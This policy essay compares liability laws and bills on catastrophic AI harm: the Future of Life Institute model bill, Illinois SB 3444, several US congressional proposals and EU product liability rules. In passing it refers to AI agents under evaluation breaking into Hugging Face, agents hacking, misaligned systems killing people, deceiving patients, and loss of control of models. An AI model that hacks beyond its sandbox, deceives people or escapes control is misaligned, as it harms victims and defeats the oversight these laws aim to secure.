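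Dean Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in which government-approved private bodies would certify developers' safety practices, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Van der Merwe and his co-authors worry that this kind of protection would remove the reason to go beyond the required standard.

Regulation can also displace lawsuits by accident. A federal appeals court threw out New York City's climate lawsuit against oil companies, holding that the Clean Air Act had displaced such claims. Weil therefore wants any AI safety law to include a *savings clause*, a statement that victims can still sue.

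### When lawsuits increase the danger

Lawsuits can make a catastrophe more likely. *Litigating Catastrophe* gives the example of the US Forest Service, which deliberately burns small areas to clear dead wood that would feed larger fires. Victims can sometimes sue if one of these fires escapes, but they usually can't if the service mishandles a fire it didn't start. Officials therefore have a reason to let the wood build up. The evidence comes from private landowners, who burn less where they face more liability, although fewer of their fires escape.

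According to the article, a lawsuit over a catastrophic risk is most likely to help when no regulation addresses the risk, the defendant is creating the danger rather than trying to reduce it, and the claim targets the underlying cause. The article tests these conditions only on rising seas and wildfires.

A claim against an AI developer passes the first test fairly easily, since federal regulation of frontier models is thin, but the second is harder to pass. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a model evaluation, and developers need such evaluations to find out how dangerous their models are. Like a controlled burn that escapes, the evaluation was meant to reduce a larger danger. If developers owe heavy damages whenever an evaluation goes wrong, they may run fewer of them.

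But OpenAI built the models it was testing, whereas the Forest Service didn't create the danger of fire. Exempting tests from liability would also remove a good reason to isolate them properly. Legislators could avoid both problems by requiring the tests and keeping developers liable for any damage the tests cause. A developer could then reduce its liability only by running the tests more safely, because it couldn't skip them.

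Under the third test, a challenge to how a developer trains and releases its models is stronger than one to a single faulty test environment. Better isolation might have prevented the break-in, but it wouldn't have changed what the agents were trying to do.

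## Testing current laws and bills

Six questions show how far a liability law could influence a developer that knowingly accepts a catastrophic risk:

- Who has to pay?
- What must victims prove about fault?
- Whose conduct counts, and does that include what an AI system did on its own?
- Does the developer pay anything for harm beyond what it owns?
- Does anyone secure the money in advance?
- Does anything happen before a catastrophe?

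| Measure | Who is liable | Standard | Conduct covered | Harm beyond assets | Money secured | Before a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute model bill (for US states) | Frontier developers | Strict | Anything a model does that causes catastrophic harm | No charge | No | Penalties if a model disrupts infrastructure |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Nobody, if the developer publishes safety documents and wasn't reckless | Recklessness or intent | Mass-casualty weapons and crimes by autonomous systems | No charge | No | Published safety plan |
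| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Developers and operators of agents | Recklessness, or lack of reasonable safeguards | Hacking by agents | Prison for executives, according to a sponsor | None reported | Charges and court orders after smaller hacks |
| CLAIM Act (US House) | Developers | Liable despite reasonable care | Harm done by agents | None reported | None reported | Compensation for smaller harms |
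| Trump America AI Act (US Senate) | Developers, and some businesses that use their systems | Negligence, strict liability or broken warranty | Harm done by AI products | None reported | None reported | Compensation for smaller harms |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, importers and some sellers | Strict, if the product is defective | Defective products, including software | Optional funds for victims | No | Compensation for smaller harms |

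None of these measures is known to charge the hypothetical developer for its $9 billion of missing liability, or to secure money in advance as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear accidents.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a template bill for state legislatures in July 2026. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm that includes at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage are added up over any 12-month period, so 100 separate deaths caused by one company's models within that time would qualify.

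A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously, a defence that California's AB 316 already bars. It also could not argue that the model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Barring those arguments would remove much of the foreseeability defence that AB 316 leaves open. Foreseeability would still matter for a developer that publishes a model's weights, because it would be liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes in the five years after publication.

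The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) gives some evidence of such contracts, reporting that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The model bill would void any contract that made a customer cover a developer's liability under the act.

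It would also exempt those customers, along with cloud providers and resellers, from liability under the act. That could be unfair to developers. If a hospital lets an agent control its ventilators without supervision and patients die, the developer might have to pay all the damages and could seek contribution only from other developers. Victims could still sue the hospital under ordinary negligence law, but they would have less reason to do so.

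#### Does the bill solve the judgment-proof problem?

The bill makes a large difference for disasters that a developer can pay for. For the hypothetical developer, these are disasters that kill between 100 and about 100,000 people. The developer would have to pay for them in full, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

The judgment-proof problem remains for larger disasters, and the developer would still refuse the $3 billion precaution. It might even take less care than it does now, because an effective negligence rule could lead it to take the $0.8 billion precaution, which would not excuse it from liability under the model bill. Victims could also sue for negligence, but that would add no pressure on a developer that would lose everything anyway.

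The institute's summary says that a single AI failure could do more harm than any "insurer can absorb". Yet the bill requires neither insurance nor minimum assets. It expressly excludes from liability lenders, passive investors and individual board members who don't manage the development or release of models. A parent company that does manage development or release would be liable, so a developer couldn't protect itself by moving its riskiest model into a subsidiary it still ran.

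Joint and several liability could also let victims recover more. If the hypothetical developer had built its model on one trained by a second company worth $1 trillion, victims could pursue $2 trillion in combined assets. But each company could still lose only what it owned, so neither would have more reason to take the $3 billion precaution.

Most near misses would not trigger the bill. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, killed nobody and is not known to have caused anything close to $1 billion in damage. Disruption of critical infrastructure is an exception, because the bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for it. The state attorney general could seek a civil penalty for such disruption that exceeds the bill's usual limit of $5 million per violation.

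Suppose the hypothetical developer's system shuts down part of a power grid for an afternoon and everyone survives. A court could in principle impose a penalty of $9 billion or more, which is close to what Weil wants. But the bill has no formula for setting the penalty and doesn't tell the court to consider the greater harm that might have happened. Because the state would receive the money, the developer could also invoke the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines.

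The attorney general could also ask for an injunction. But the bill makes developers pay for catastrophic harm without prohibiting any conduct that leads to it, so it is hard to see what a court could forbid in advance.

Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) describes a companion bill for smaller accidents. The bill would apply state product liability law to frontier models. Together, the two bills would cover most harms that a developer can pay for.

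If a single state passed the catastrophe bill, the law could affect developers everywhere. It would apply whenever a model was available in that state, even if all the victims lived elsewhere. Supporters of strict liability might welcome that reach, but developers would probably challenge it as one state's attempt to regulate events in other states.

### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois considered almost the opposite rule for disasters of similar size. State Senator Bill Cunningham's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A misaligned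 system that deliberately killed people would fit the second description.

To qualify for protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until it released the model, and publish a report on its tests. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor the model after release, but the developer would have kept its protection even if it neglected that monitoring. The bill didn't say how safe a model had to be. A developer would have had a reason to promise little, since it could lose its protection by breaking a promise before release.

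A developer could have skipped even these documents if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. This exemption would have favoured developers that trust their own low estimates of risk.

Developers that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly could not receive protection. The hypothetical developer knew the risk and accepted it, but it would probably still have qualified, because refusing the $3 billion precaution is hard to call reckless.

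The next table compares what the developer would owe if every state adopted one bill or the other, assuming that the developer has published its documents and wasn't reckless, and that its system kills people in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

| Deaths | Harm | Developer pays under the model bill | Developer pays under SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | $0.99 billion | Whatever existing law requires | Whatever existing law requires |
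| 100 | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| 50,000 | $500 billion | $500 billion | Nothing |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | $1 trillion | Nothing |

Under SB 3444 the hundredth death could have saved the developer almost $1 billion.

A shield in Illinois alone would have had a smaller effect, because only about 4 per cent of Americans live there. If the million victims were spread evenly across the country and each state applied its own law, the 960,000 outside Illinois could still claim $9.6 trillion. The developer would lose everything it had with or without the shield, so the Illinois law would hurt only victims in Illinois. For the disaster that kills 50,000 people, the shield would save the developer about $20 billion, or $20 million in expectation. The shield would matter far more if the disaster happened mostly in Chicago.

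PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes OpenAI's support as a shift from resisting restrictive bills to promoting one that critics considered unusually permissive. Anthropic opposed the bill. Some kind of shield has a respectable argument behind it. A developer could also satisfy the bill by writing a protocol and letting a federal agency test its models. Outside tests might reveal a danger that lawsuits would address too late.

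The Illinois bill required too little in exchange for its liability shield, since developers would only have had to provide a few documents. If every state offered the shield, it would be worth up to $1 billion to the hypothetical developer, which would be willing to spend $0.8 billion on a precaution to get it.

The Illinois Senate never voted on the bill. Its AI subcommittee received it in February, and the deadline to advance it passed on 22 May after three extensions. The bill then returned to the Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and BillTrack50 (2026) showed no further action by mid-July. It will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless the legislature revives it.

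Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, in July. It regulates AI developers but doesn't let injured people sue under it, as Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* explains.

### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is making creators liable for what they build, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). He and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law is good enough.

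Existing law doesn't clearly do what Bessent describes. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, and Weil warned that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, yet nobody would be liable. Bessent's reasoning therefore supports new legislation more than it supports leaving the law alone.

#### Hawley and Murphy's bill

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made a similar point at a hearing on 30 September. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he called AI agents products and said their makers should pay if a recklessly designed one crashed a hospital emergency room. Other Republicans were less keen, and Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, arguing that it could slow American technology. Democrats on the panel thought voluntary promises were too weak, and Richard Blumenthal dismissed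 the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge as unenforceable. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the hearing ended without agreement.

The next day, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two main rules. A company that knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it didn't install reasonable safeguards even though it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.

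Because of the phrase "had reason to know", a developer could not escape liability by declining to test whether its agents can hack. The phrase would also have helped plaintiffs in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where they may struggle to prove that OpenAI's staff knew what the agents were doing. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities, so it plainly knew that they had some. The argument would be about whether its isolation and monitoring were reasonable.

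Murphy said executives would face prison. Shavell argued in the 1980s that imprisonment is most useful when offenders have too little money to be deterred by fines, which is true of any company that could cause a $10 trillion harm. Executives also couldn't pass a prison sentence on to an insurer. But a 1-in-1,000 chance of prison may not deter a confident executive. The threat would be more effective if prosecutors also used it after smaller break-ins, which the bill would allow.

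The bill covers only hacking. A developer whose system helped a terrorist make a pathogen, or deceived patients in a clinical trial, would not face these penalties unless the system also broke into a computer. The bill was still a proposal on 9 November, when Dickinson Wright described it.

#### Trahan's CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc.

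Unlike the model bill, the CLAIM Act has no reported minimum of 100 deaths. It would therefore apply strict liability, or something close to it, to ordinary accidents, where developers can pay and the standard works best. If the hypothetical developer's system broke into a company's servers and caused a $10 million loss, the company could recover that amount without identifying a mistake. The developer would still pay nothing for the disaster that the break-in might have become. If the break-in had a 10 per cent chance of happening, the developer's expected liability would rise by at most $1 million, compared with a shortfall of $9 billion.

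#### Two bills that treat AI as a product

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, released as a discussion draft in March, would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties. It would cover financial loss, damage to reputation and psychological harm as well as physical injury, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Victims would not have to describe a safer alternative design if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". That could help victims of a misaligned model, since nobody may know how to build an aligned one. But they would still have to persuade a court that releasing such a model was manifestly unreasonable, even if many competitors had released similar ones.

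Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft by late March. It would override some state AI laws but let states adopt stronger protections. Barnes & Thornburg expect many state laws to survive.

Hawley and Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin had already introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue over defects, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the maker.

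Under the AI LEAD Act, a business that uses an AI system could ask a court to dismiss the business from a lawsuit if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). If the developer was bankrupt, the business might have to stay in the case. That gives large customers a small reason to avoid developers who can't pay for accidents. This incentive wouldn't help much with a $10 trillion harm, which would bankrupt the customers too.

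#### What would happen to state law?

A federal safety law could weaken liability, even without mentioning damages, by overriding the state laws under which victims sue. In June, Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Trahan discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). According to Hujber, the draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models but kept common-law remedies and laws that apply to everyone.

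The two have since introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. If the Act treats state law as the June draft did, victims could still sue for negligence. A state statute such as the model bill would be more vulnerable, because it singles out the development of AI models. Its drafters may have anticipated this, since the model bill declares frontier development abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law".

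The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) could also produce evidence for lawsuits. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes losing control of a model, even if nobody gets hurt. Records of such incidents would help juries estimate how often near misses happen. Whitford's *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (2026) reports that on 1 September Trahan was still urging a House committee to take up the bill.

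Anthropic has circulated a competing draft, the AEGIS Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that it would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in the blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that the draft is too weak to justify overriding any state safety law. A promise to preserve common law may not protect liability statutes such as AB 316.

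Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if a federal judge found a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The hypothetical developer's system has an expected death toll of 1,000, but a judge might not consider a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Anthropic promised revisions after safety advocates objected that the bill would make dangerous models harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). As of 5 November, the bill was still a private draft.

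Congress had not passed any federal AI law by mid-October, when it was out of session for the midterm elections. Its term ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

### Europe

In 2020 the European Parliament recommended strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The insurance would have secured money in advance, but the Parliament also wanted to cap total compensation for deaths and injuries at €2 million per event, which would be €2 per victim if a million people died.

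The European Commission took a more cautious approach in its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, which kept fault as the basis of liability. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance for a later review.

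That review will not happen because the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. It had announced in February that it would do so because it foresaw no agreement. Industry groups had argued that the directive was unnecessary alongside the EU's other new rules. Axel Voss, who was steering the directive through the Parliament, said that withdrawing it would benefit big technology companies.

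The EU kept the revised Product Liability Directive, which member countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software as a product, while American courts have not settled whether it is one. Victims can sue an AI developer as the manufacturer. If the developer is outside the EU, they can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative.

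Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not for property used exclusively for work or data used professionally. Hugging Face could not have used the directive to recover its costs from the break-in.

Victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts can presume a defect if the developer withholds evidence, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. A developer can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although countries may restrict this defence. The defence could not protect a developer that knew about the defect and released the system anyway.

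Under the old rules, countries could cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, but the cap had to be at least €70 million. The new directive removes that option and doesn't require insurance or minimum assets, so the practical limit on what a developer can pay is its assets. If the liable companies are insolvent, countries may set up funds for their victims, preferably without public money. A fund that other companies paid into would help the victims but wouldn't increase the bankrupt developer's losses.
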